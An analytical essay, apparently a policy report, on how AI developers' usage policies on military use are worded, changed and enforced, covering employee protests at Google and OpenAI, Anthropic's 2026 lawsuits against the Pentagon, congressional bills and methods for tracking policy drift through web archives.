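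Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a system that combines automatic detection with user reports. It applies to the features of Claude's consumer service that fall under the EU law. User reports are unlikely to reveal much surveillance, because the conversation is seen only by the user who asked for the tracking and never by the person being tracked.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison across companies. It scores 13 developers on how much they disclose. Five of its 100 indicators concern usage policies. They cover who may use the model, what uses the policy permits and forbids, how the developer enforces it, how often it does so, and whether the rules vary by region. On these five, Anthropic scored 100 per cent, Google 80, OpenAI 60 and Meta 40, and the average was 69.

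That average makes the industry look better than it should, because all 13 companies got the two points for saying who may use the model and for what. Each therefore had 40 per cent before any points for enforcement. Meta scored 40 per cent, so it earned nothing for the other three indicators. Without those two points, the average falls to 49 per cent.

OpenAI's disclosures about enforcement have also become less detailed. Wan and colleagues quote a passage OpenAI supplied for the 2024 index that describes its classifiers, its human reviewers, and the warnings, suspensions and bans users might face. The document they quote for 2025 mentions only that a model can refuse to use its image tool when a prompt may break the rules. This weakens OpenAI's case for relying on safeguards, because people need to know more about how safeguards work if they are to trust them over a written policy.

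Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures disclosure, not how well a company enforces its rules. It dropped its earlier indicators on whether developers justify enforcement decisions and allow appeals, which would have shown something about how they handle doubtful cases. None of its five usage policy indicators covers the exceptions a developer has granted to particular customers, so Anthropic could get full marks on them without disclosing what its contract allowed the Pentagon to do. The index also reports that 30 per cent of the developers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent in 2024.

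## What unclear rules do to employees' trust

Customers read an AI developer's usage rules to learn what they may do with the model, while employees read them to learn what other people will do with their work. At a company that builds tractors and tanks, an engineer who objects to tanks can ask to work on tractors instead. An AI developer can rarely offer that choice, because an engineer who makes a model better at reading maps helps both ambulance crews and bomber crews. A company-wide rule on military use is often the only assurance available to an engineer who objects to military work.

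These promises also affect where people choose to work. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the agreement ruled out using DeepMind's technology for "military or intelligence purposes", according to Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Sofia Liguori, who joined the lab in 2023 to work on electricity grids, told Biddle (2026) that it was "a dream company" (*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan (2026) that staff had long taken pride in "doing AI for good" (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). The researcher now feared that the same work might harm people.

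### Trusting leaders and predicting them

An employee can believe that the company's leaders mean well and still not know what those leaders will approve. Unclear rules make their decisions harder to predict, so staff have to rely more on trust. When employees asked Shoker about "lawful purposes", she answered that they had to decide whether they trusted their leaders "to respond effectively in case something goes wrong".

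At a DeepMind staff meeting in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who ran the lab until August, said the lab was "leaning more" into defence work. Tom Lue, its vice president of global affairs, said the test for such work was whether "the benefits substantially exceed the risks", according to Claw Times, summarising a Business Insider report. An employee could trust Lue to apply this test honestly and still not know whether it allowed Google to help choose bombing targets.

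Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, had less trust in leadership. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he recalls senior managers telling him throughout March that leadership cared about these issues and would not sign a contract allowing all lawful uses. He expected Google to sign because it had many government contracts, had given way to the government before and was facing antitrust cases. He also thought its AI principles had become too vague to stop it. Google signed in April, as he had predicted. Readers can't check his account of the private conversations, as he acknowledges.

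A clearly worded rule doesn't make a company predictable if the company can easily withdraw it. Google's 2018 promise not to build weapons was fairly specific, but an employee who relied on it in 2024 would have been wrong about what Google would allow two years later.

### The Maven protest

Google made that promise after a staff revolt. In March 2018 Gizmodo revealed that the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven (Gray, 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*). By April nearly 4,000 employees had signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, which began "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war". They asked Google to cancel the project and to "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" against ever building warfare technology (Software Ethics Casebook, *April 2018 Open Letter*). They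 also warned that Maven would damage Google's ability "to compete for talent" (Digital Trends).

About a dozen Google employees resigned in May. One told Gizmodo (2018) of being "less and less impressed" with how the company treated people's concerns. Google then decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published its principles. The signatories got less than they had asked for, since Google still allowed itself to do other military work.

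Pulse Nigeria's *Thousands of Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to stop providing AI* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had 70,000 employees, so fewer than 6 per cent had signed the letter. This small minority was enough to change the company's policy, but the letter doesn't show what the other employees thought.

### After Google dropped its promise

Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who had left Google in 2023, said he was "very disappointed" when the company withdrew the promise in February 2025. Hassabis had announced the change, but he later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". On his last day, in June 2026, Turner pointed out the contradiction in an internal channel, and he reports that many colleagues said they were disappointed.

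That denial may have hurt trust more than the vague new wording did. Google had given a reason for dropping its promise, which employees could accept or reject. Employees who are told that nothing has changed have less reason to believe the company about its remaining principles.

After the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026, staff at its competitors Google and OpenAI signed an open letter on 26 February called "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged their leaders to keep refusing the Pentagon permission to use their models for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight", according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. They also argued that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other, a tactic that worked only "if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in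 HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*. The tactic would have been harder to use if every company had stated its limits clearly.

An early count by The Decoder found 175 signatories from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. By 28 February there were 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later put the total at nearly a thousand. Diop's *Google and OpenAI Employees Sign Letter Backing Anthropic in Pentagon Standoff* reports that, according to the organisers, about half had withheld their names.

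| Letter | Signatories | Request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff to Pichai, April 2018 | Nearly 4,000 | Cancel Maven and ban warfare technology | Google let the contract lapse and published its principles |
| DeepMind and research staff to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, February 2026 | About 250 | Stop any deal that crosses the red lines | Dean backed Anthropic in court; Google signed in April |
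| Google and OpenAI staff to their leaders, February 2026 | Nearly 1,000 | Refuse mass domestic surveillance and autonomous killing | OpenAI signed on 27 February, Google in April |
| Google staff to Pichai, April 2026 | More than 600, later about 1,000 | Refuse all classified work | Google signed |

Some people signed more than one letter, so adding the totals would count them more than once. Turner, for example, wrote the petition to Dean and signed the April letter.

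### What OpenAI told its staff

OpenAI's leaders explained their Pentagon agreement to staff twice in five days. At a meeting on 27 February, hours before he announced the deal, Sam Altman said the government would let OpenAI build its own "safety stack" of technical and human controls, and would not force the company to make a model do a task it had refused. He also said the government was willing to put OpenAI's red lines in the contract (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*). Staff heard that foreign surveillance had been the leadership's hardest issue, but that national security officers "can't do their jobs" without it.

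Altman met staff again on 3 March, after the Iran war had begun. He told them that an employee might think the strike on Iran was good and the Venezuela operation bad, but "You don't get to weigh in on that" (The Pulse of NH, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*). According to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*, the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical expertise but didn't want its opinion of particular military actions. Altman also conceded that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Tom's Guide, *Leaked transcript*).

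The two accounts are compatible, since a company can rule out certain uses in advance and still have no say over individual missions. But an employee who heard about the red lines on Friday could easily have hoped for more influence than Altman described on Tuesday. His second account was less reassuring but more useful for predicting how the military would use the model, and staff would have benefited from hearing it before OpenAI signed.

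Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI since November 2024, announced her resignation on 7 March. She wrote that AI had "an important role in national security", but that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. She complained that OpenAI had announced its Pentagon deal "without the guardrails defined", though she still had "deep respect" for Altman (The Nightly, *OpenAI hardware chief Caitlin Kalinowski resigns over Pentagon AI deal*). She called the issue "a governance concern first and foremost" (The Next Web, 2026).

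Her resignation is the best evidence here that unclear rules can lead an employee to quit. She accepted military work and respected the chief executive, so neither pacifism nor personal distrust explains why she left.

OpenAI added its surveillance terms to the contract that same week. Altman told staff in an internal post, which he also published on X, that the additions would "make our principles very clear", according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Confirms OpenAI Technology Deployment Inside Pentagon Systems*. Employees may have helped bring this about, but outside critics were demanding the same thing, and the public record doesn't show which group had more influence.

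### Google's April agreement

In late April more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified work with the Pentagon (Quartz, 2026). They included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. The employees argued that Google could not monitor its models on a classified network, which left "trust us" as the only guardrail. The February letter had asked for just two red lines. Employees who can't predict or check what a flexible rule will allow have good reason to ask for a blanket ban, even if they would accept some of the work the ban would forbid.

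According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, Liguori told Bloomberg that the company had responded to such worries by encouraging staff to trust its leaders. "But it's all left very broad," she said. Google signed the deal anyway, and Turner learned of it from a Signal group at 11.45 at night. He says Google never announced it internally. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Beatrice Nolan said that many colleagues still didn't know about the agreement, and some hadn't heard of the letter against it.

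Turner left on 9 June, and a Google director resigned that month over the Pentagon contracts (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, left in October. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon used its AI and to have no veto over that use (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*).

Clearer rules would have met only some of their objections. Turner wanted binding limits, but the contract said only that the AI "should not be used for" mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Firmer wording might have satisfied him. Liguori objected to Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries, so clearer wording would probably not have kept her. The agreement was also not the only reason people were unhappy. In August, insiders told Fortune (2026) about a "bruising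 internal fight over defense contracts" as well as delayed models and the loss of prominent colleagues.

The 2026 protest failed, unlike the Maven protest, and staff had less leverage this time. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees and that the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Google could also point out that its competitors had accepted similar terms. Still, The New York Times reported in March that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after the earlier protest and might back out again.

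### The employees who didn't sign

The April 2026 letter drew about a quarter as many signatures as the Maven letter. Google's staff may have become more willing to do military work, but they may also have been afraid to sign or unaware of the letter. Liguori told the BBC that colleagues feared retaliation and that, in principle, she could never criticise Google. According to 王, Google replied that staff had safe channels for raising concerns and that its policies forbade retaliation. In November, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) credited Liguori with helping to force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff.

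Employees who favour defence work have little reason to petition a company that already does it, so letters undercount them. Even some of the protesters supported some of this work. The 25-page proposal that Turner sent to Hassabis would have let Google support missile defence, logistics and much intelligence analysis. An anonymous survey of the whole staff would be much better evidence than signatures. It could ask employees whether they trust their leaders and which of ten sample uses the policy allows. If most trusted their leaders but disagreed about the ten uses, the wording would be the problem.

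Research on other employers gives some idea of what to expect. Organisational psychologists use the term "psychological contract" for what employees believe their employer owes them, whether or not it is written down. Robinson (1996), in *Trust and Breach of the Psychological Contract*, followed 125 newly hired managers for two and a half years. Those who trusted their employer at the start were less likely to report a broken promise later, and those who did report one lost less trust than their more sceptical colleagues.

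This suggests that a well-liked AI company can keep its rules vague for some time before its staff object, and that careful wording offers limited protection, because what matters is whether employees think a promise was broken. But promises to a newly hired manager usually concern things like pay and promotion, while a promise not to build weapons protects other people. Thompson and Bunderson (2003), in *Violations of Principle*, argue that a cause can be part of what an employer offers its staff, who may feel betrayed if the company abandons it, even if the company has treated them well. This fits Liguori and Turner, but the argument is theoretical and they are only two people.

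### Whether vague wording keeps a workforce together

A developer may employ both pacifists and former soldiers, and any precise rule on military work will disappoint somebody. Open-ended wording lets them keep working together, a benefit Eisenberg called "unified diversity". This is a respectable reason for vagueness, since most employees will never work on a military project and making them all vote on hypothetical wars would take too much time from their other work.

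The benefit of vague wording lasts until the company has to apply it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a precise rule allowing some military work would make ten employees resign at once. Under a vague rule, nobody resigns at first. If staff later discover a military contract, the same ten leave, along with five who could have accepted the work but feel misled. The company then loses 15 people instead of ten, so the vague rule leads to fewer resignations on average only if the chance of discovery is below two in three.

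OpenAI's contract was public from the start, and staff were questioning Altman about it within days. Google said much less about its agreement. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told Beatrice Nolan that Google's agreement had not caused as much public or internal debate as OpenAI's. Employees are least able to check classified work, so a company that cares only about keeping its staff gains most from vague rules there.

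## Who can hold a developer to its policy

Google's employees could not stop the company from signing its Pentagon agreement, so holding a developer accountable for dropping or waiving a rule may require somebody outside the company. Accountability means that one party has to answer to another for its conduct. The second party needs information about that conduct and a sanction it can impose if the answer is poor.

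Usage policies make customers answer to the developer for how they use its model. The developer monitors their use as far as it can and can close their accounts. The policies don't name anyone the developer must answer to when it rewrites a rule or waives one for a government. Outsiders have to find a duty elsewhere, such as in consumer law or a statute, or rely on publicity.

Precise wording makes clear what would break the policy. Anyone could compare a military contract with OpenAI's old ban on "military and warfare", whereas a company that promises "appropriate" judgment can always reply that its judgment was appropriate. But enforcing even a clear policy requires information about what the developer is doing and a way to penalize violations.

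### Customers and the right to change the rules

Suppose a Danish hospital group picks a developer partly because its policy bans weapons work. A year later the developer deletes the ban and signs a contract with an air force. The hospitals would struggle to win a lawsuit, because the weapons clause is a promise customers make to the developer, and the developer never promised the hospitals anything about its other customers. The hospitals have also lost no money, so a court would have little to compensate.

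Even if a judge read the clause as the developer's own promise, the terms of service normally reserve a right to change the policy, which defeats most private claims. To win, the hospitals must show that the developer broke a term that was in force at the time. Replacing a term is not a breach if the contract allows it and the developer gives any notice it promised. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce a promise that one side can change at will, because they consider it illusory, but that would not help the hospitals, who need the promise to bind the developer. Clauses that reserve a right to make exceptions, such as Anthropic's paragraph on government customers, protect a company that waives its rule in much the same way.

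A large customer could negotiate better terms, such as the right to leave with a refund if the developer removes a named clause. Precise wording would matter, because the customer could easily prove that the developer had deleted a ban on weapons development but could argue for years about whether it had abandoned "responsible use".

A developer's published documents can also be used against its customers. Developers describe a model's tests and risks in a system card. According to Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards*, a company that builds a product on the model may face claims that it should have known about a risk in the card, and may have to allow for that risk in its own usage restrictions.

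Customers who can't sue a developer can still switch to a competitor, or reward a company that keeps its word. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Amodei told employees that the public and the media saw them as "the heroes" and that the company was "#2 in the App store". An appeals court quoted this in April as evidence that the refusal had brought Anthropic some financial benefit. Anthropic's two red lines were short enough to fit in a news report, but customers are much less likely to react to a rule they can't interpret or an exception they never hear about.

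### Regulators and deceptive claims

The US Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against a company that misleads consumers about something that matters to their choices, even without a contract with that company. For example, a New Mexico jury has found Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections.

A right to change the policy is a weaker defence against this kind of claim, because it doesn't let a company misdescribe what it is doing now. Changing a policy can also lead to a claim. In 2004 the commission charged Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, with loosening its privacy policy and applying the new terms to information it had already collected. A developer that permits weapons work from next month is in a safer position, because it isn't going back on terms under which people handed over their data.

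A regulator would have the strongest case against a company that secretly waived its own policy. If a company advertises that nobody may use its model for weapons while a private contract lets an army do so, the advertisement is false. OpenAI and Anthropic have reduced the risk of such a case by disclosing that they may make exceptions, though they don't disclose which ones they have made.

OpenAI's red line on autonomous weapons is more open to legal challenge, because the public version has no conditions and the version in the Pentagon contract does. A regulator would still have to prove that the contract permits something the red line rules out, which depends on what "direct" means, and that consumers care about this when they choose a chatbot. If OpenAI had written that its models never select targets for weapons, an investigator could compare that statement with the contract and with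 records of how the models were used. Courts often dismiss looser commitments as puffery, meaning sales talk that no reasonable buyer relies on.

A federal case is also unlikely for political reasons. The president appoints the commission's members, and this administration demanded that suppliers drop their limits, so it has little reason to penalise one that agreed. State attorneys general are more independent, but they would struggle to obtain a classified contract.

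### Shareholders

Shareholders can sue a listed company over false statements that affected its share price, but a common defence there too is that the statement was puffery, meaning it was too vague to be proved false. Investors could disprove a company's statement that it has no contract for targeting software, but not a statement that it supports responsible innovation.

A developer that loosens a rule to win defence work may well become more valuable, in which case shareholders who object on moral grounds would have no financial loss to claim. They can still propose resolutions at the annual meeting, but the founders of Google and Meta control most of the votes at those companies.

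In 2026 some investors went to court in support of Anthropic, which had kept its rule. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the Nathan Cummings Foundation and Investor Advocates for Social Justice among the company's supporters.

### What Anthropic's lawsuits decided

Anthropic filed two cases against the Pentagon on 9 March 2026 because the department had relied on two statutes to declare the company a supply-chain risk. A federal district court in California heard one case, which also covered Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit heard the other.

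| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court | Temporarily blocks the orders and the first designation |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Leaves the second designation in force while it considers the case |
| 27 August | District court | Rules the orders and the first designation unlawful |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the second designation by two votes to one |

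The March injunction restored the situation as it stood on 27 February, before the orders, but didn't require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. In April, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit did not rule on the merits in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the risk of judges managing how the military buys AI "during an active military conflict".

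In August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had not given the company a proper hearing. The statute behind the first designation concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that description. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, dated after the orders it was meant to justify. Two days after signing it, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government had also stopped arguing that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, and relied instead on the risk that a future version might contain hidden changes.

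The D.C. Circuit took that risk more seriously. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply-chain risk under the statute (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

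Both results can stand because the measures differed in scope. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but the government may not ban Anthropic from every agency or forbid a defence contractor to use Claude for unrelated business. The courts still disagree about free speech, since Lin found illegal retaliation and the D.C. majority did not.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018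 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive.

All these rulings concern the government's power to punish or exclude a supplier. None decides whether a usage policy binds the company that wrote it, because nobody had accused Anthropic of breaking its own policy. The judges did not have to interpret the policy, although the April order mentions a disagreement over whether the policy allowed certain uses in military operations. Lin recorded that an Anthropic executive had questioned one such use, and that Amodei later told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

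Clear limits might still have helped Anthropic in court. Katsas was worried about functions that the department "deems contractually authorized", and vague terms make the two sides more likely to disagree about what is authorised. With a precise restriction, a judge can distinguish a supplier that enforces a limit it disclosed before the sale from one that might refuse without warning. Clearer limits wouldn't have satisfied the Pentagon, which objected to any limit beyond the law.

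The September ruling also gives developers an incentive to drop their limits. A supplier that insists on them risks losing all its Pentagon business, and nothing in these cases would penalise one that gives them up.

### What journalists and court records can bring out

Journalists can supply information that other enforcers lack, though they can't fine a developer. The Intercept's 2024 report on OpenAI's deleted ban was powerful because the old text named a whole field of work and the new one didn't. A change from "appropriate oversight" to "suitable oversight" would have given a reporter nothing to ask about. Archives keep the old version, so a company can't deny what it used to forbid.

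Contracts are harder to get than policies. The Intercept, working with Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and for later amendments. The government withheld the descriptions of products it had since added, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also blacked out OpenAI's oversight terms.

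The act covers the records of US federal agencies, not those of companies. It can't be used to obtain a developer's internal records of a decision to grant an exception, or a contract with a foreign army unless a US agency holds a copy. It also relies on the customer to disclose the supplier's terms, and the customer has its own reasons for secrecy.

Anthropic's lawsuit revealed details that the records request had not. According to Lin's ruling, by January 2026 the usage policy for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations and certain intelligence collection, although the two red lines remained. Lin also called the Pentagon version "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic could not enforce technically or monitor directly.

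According to a declaration by Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to ask for an exception to the red lines. This is one side's account in a bitter lawsuit. If it is accurate, Anthropic was prepared to waive even its firmest rules case by case, and the public learned of this only because the company went to court.

A reporter who obtains a contract can check it against the developer's public rule more easily if the rule is precise. OpenAI and its critics can keep arguing over whether the "autonomous systems" in the 2025 papers conflict with its red lines, because neither text is specific enough to contradict the other.

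### Bills in Congress

In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin told Pentagon nominees that there was "really no law" to guide them on AI, and added, "That's on us", according to Newswav. She introduced the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) lists three purposes for which the bill would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI, including launching nuclear weapons. Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported that month that other Democrats, including Senator Adam Schiff, were working on similar limits.

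| Bill | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin, March) | No killing without human authorisation, but the defense secretary can grant a waiver | No mass surveillance inside the country |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand, June) | Heavy regulation of fully autonomous weapons | Heavy regulation of domestic surveillance |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act (Coons, June) | Operators must be able to monitor a system and switch it off | No mass surveillance of people inside the United States |

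Kirsten Gillibrand had no co-sponsors when she announced her bill, and planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the annual defence bill, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). Slotkin predicted that her own limits would be in the defence bill's base text, which she took as a sign of bipartisan agreement, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. The Senate Armed Services Committee then approved a draft with rules on AI and autonomous weapons, the Arms Control Association reported. By mid-October none of these limits was law. The full House had passed its own version of the defence bill, but the Senate's was still the committee's text, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

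A statute would fill several of the gaps that other enforcers leave. It would bind the Pentagon directly, whichever company's model it used, so the department could not avoid a limit by switching to the supplier with the loosest contract. Congress can also demand classified information and withhold money, powers that a developer's policy does not give to any outsider.

Legislators can be as vague as companies, however. Slotkin's bill, as quoted by Responsible Statecraft, would ban autonomous killing "without appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase comes from the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09 and is so flexible that an inspector would still have to guess how much judgment was enough.

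Senator Chris Coons's bill is more precise on this point. According to his office's *RAIDA One Pager* (2026), it requires that operators be able to "manually disengage or deactivate" a system. A tester can check this. The bill's surveillance ban protects everyone inside the United States, including the visitors and undocumented immigrants whom OpenAI's March terms leave out. Congress would still have to decide how many people must be watched for surveillance to count as "mass".

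### Whether the limits belong to Congress

Many people on both sides of the Anthropic dispute would prefer Congress to set these limits. Slotkin blames lawmakers for the lack of rules. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a vital supplier reserving control over lawful military uses. The Pentagon's spokesman has said that the department doesn't want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, a law against both would restrict little of what the department wants to do.

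The case for having Congress set the rules is strongest on surveillance. Whether the army may search Americans' location records is a question about citizens' rights, which AI companies have no special knowledge of and no mandate to settle.

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was partly about its product. In a January email that Lin quotes, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's "understanding of how these particular models behave". Congress can decide whether the military may have weapons that choose their own targets, but it can't easily judge whether this year's Claude is reliable enough to run one. A tyre maker can likewise rate a tyre for 190 kilometres an hour without taking over the job of setting speed limits. A developer can reasonably set such limits even after Congress has acted, provided it states them before the sale.

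A federal law on the Pentagon's use of AI would also leave developers free to relax their rules for other customers, such as foreign armies or private security firms. Developers could handle those exceptions with a procedure borrowed from Slotkin's bill. Under the bill, the defense secretary could waive the ban on autonomous killing only in writing, and could not delegate the decision. The bill also provides for unclassified notifications, although classified annexes could hold back key details, according to the summary in congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's makes a named executive responsible for an exception or commits the company to announcing it.

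## How to measure policy drift

Legislators, customers and reporters who want to hold a developer to its policy have to show how far the policy has changed. A few people with a spreadsheet can do this by collecting every version, checking which requests on a fixed list each one allows, and measuring how the answers change. This works better than counting edits, because two versions can share most of their words and still permit different things.

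### Where to find the old versions

The developer's own site is the best place to start. Anthropic keeps its superseded policies online, and its 2024 version links to the previous one. These copies show when each version took effect, which matters more than when someone saved the page. But developers decide what stays online, and their accounts of a change may omit the important part, as OpenAI's changelog did in 2024.

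The Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public store of old web pages, is independent of the developers, but its coverage is patchy. *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2020) searched it for privacy policies, starting from 5.2 million saved homepages. For about 5 per cent of those homepages, the archive had no copy of the policy page from the same half-year. Researchers also can't tell which country the archive's crawler visited from, which matters if a company shows different terms in different places. *PolicyLR* (2024), which compared apps' current privacy policies with versions from before 2018, also found that several of the current addresses did not exist in 2017, so the researchers had to find the old policies by hand through archived homepages.

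Open Terms Archive saves terms of service as text, which makes versions easier to compare. According to its *Generative AI services*, the Sciences Po Law School Clinic maintains the AI collection, which covers the most popular services' terms in English and as they apply in the European Union. Wording that a company shows only to Americans could therefore be missing. Anyone can download the collection as a dataset with one dated file per version. The instructions give the date order in file names as year, day, month. This may be a mistake, and checking a file against a known date would confirm the order before sorting. The project's notes can also miss changes, as Bai's memo missed the deletion of OpenAI's military ban.

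ConductAtlas checks policies most closely. According to ConductAtlas' *How the archive is captured and verified*, it fetches 789 documents from 343 platforms every day, computes a hash of each one (a short code that changes if the text does), and compares the text when the hash is new. But it first saved Anthropic's usage policy on 6 March 2026 and OpenAI's on 11 May, after most of the changes that matter here. It also records many trivial changes. Of the four it logged to OpenAI's policy between May and July 2026, one concerned apostrophes and the other three, including the one in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Usage Policies* (2026), concerned the page's language menu.

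ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026) lists the Pentagon's supply-chain designation of 27 February as a high-severity "acceptable use change", although the designation was the government's punishment of Anthropic for refusing to change its policy. A note further down explains that the entry is editorial and did not come from comparing documents. Anyone who counted entries without reading the notes would wrongly conclude that Anthropic had changed its policy that day.

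### Summaries that nobody has read

A language model writes many of ConductAtlas's summaries, including its current page on Anthropic's policy, which the service labels "not read by a person". That page presents old rules as new. It says the November 2026 version "now explicitly" divides its requirements into three categories and prohibits weapons development, but ConductAtlas had described the same three categories in the 2025 version, and Anthropic has restricted weapons work since 2023. The page also lists throttling (limiting how much a customer can use the model) as a new penalty, although it was already in the 2024 text.

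ConductAtlas admits that its classifications contain errors and keeps a public log of corrections. It also uses Anthropic's Claude models to rate the severity of clauses, including clauses in Anthropic's own policies. There is no sign that this has biased the ratings, but a researcher can easily avoid this conflict of interest by using another company's model.

ConductAtlas' own measure of drift, its *Policy Drift Analysis*, counts three significant changes by Anthropic since March 2026, one of them "negative for consumers". Two of the three were to the privacy policy. The negative one seems to be the rewrite of the usage policy, which ConductAtlas detected on 9 October, 34 days before it took effect. That rewrite made the weapons rules stricter. A ban on arming drones may be bad for a customer who wants to arm one, but it is good for the people who could be attacked. A measure of drift should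 therefore report whether a rule became looser or stricter, so that readers can decide for themselves whether the change is an improvement.

These archives are most useful for finding and confirming texts. The record for each version should include its effective date, the full page and, if one exists, a matching copy from a second archive. It should also include related documents, such as principles, licences and announcements about government customers, because Google withdrew its weapons pledge and Meta exempted its allies without editing their customer policies.

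### What researchers learned from privacy policies

Researchers have measured changes in privacy policies for years, and some of their methods also apply to AI developers' rules. Amos and colleagues built the largest collection of old privacy policies, with 1,071,488 versions from more than 130,000 websites over two decades. They took one snapshot of each site per half-year, as close as possible to the end of March or September. To filter out pages that weren't privacy policies, they trained a classifier on documents they had labelled by hand. Two researchers independently labelled the same 100 documents, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

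Amos and colleagues counted an update as significant if the new text was at most 95 per cent similar to the old. By that measure, updates rose sharply in early 2018, just as the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect. To check whether the law was the cause, they compared policies that used phrases associated with it with policies that didn't. Policies with those phrases had grown by an average of 136 lines since the previous snapshot, and the rest by 15. A similar comparison could test whether AI developers' rules change around the dates of defence contracts, though with four companies and a handful of versions the evidence would be much weaker.

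Both of their settings are too coarse for military rules. Deleting "military and warfare" from a policy of 1,522 words, the median length of a privacy policy in late 2019, would leave 99.8 per cent of the words in place, so the change would not count as significant. Half-yearly snapshots can also skip a version. Anthropic's policy of 6 June 2024, the first known to include the exception for governments, was in force for only 20 days, so snapshots from late March and late September would both miss it.

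They also looked for phrases that had become more common. The share of policies containing "may include" rose by 24 percentage points between its lowest and highest levels, and the share containing "may collect" by 22. They suggested that privacy policies might be getting more ambiguous but left the question to later work.

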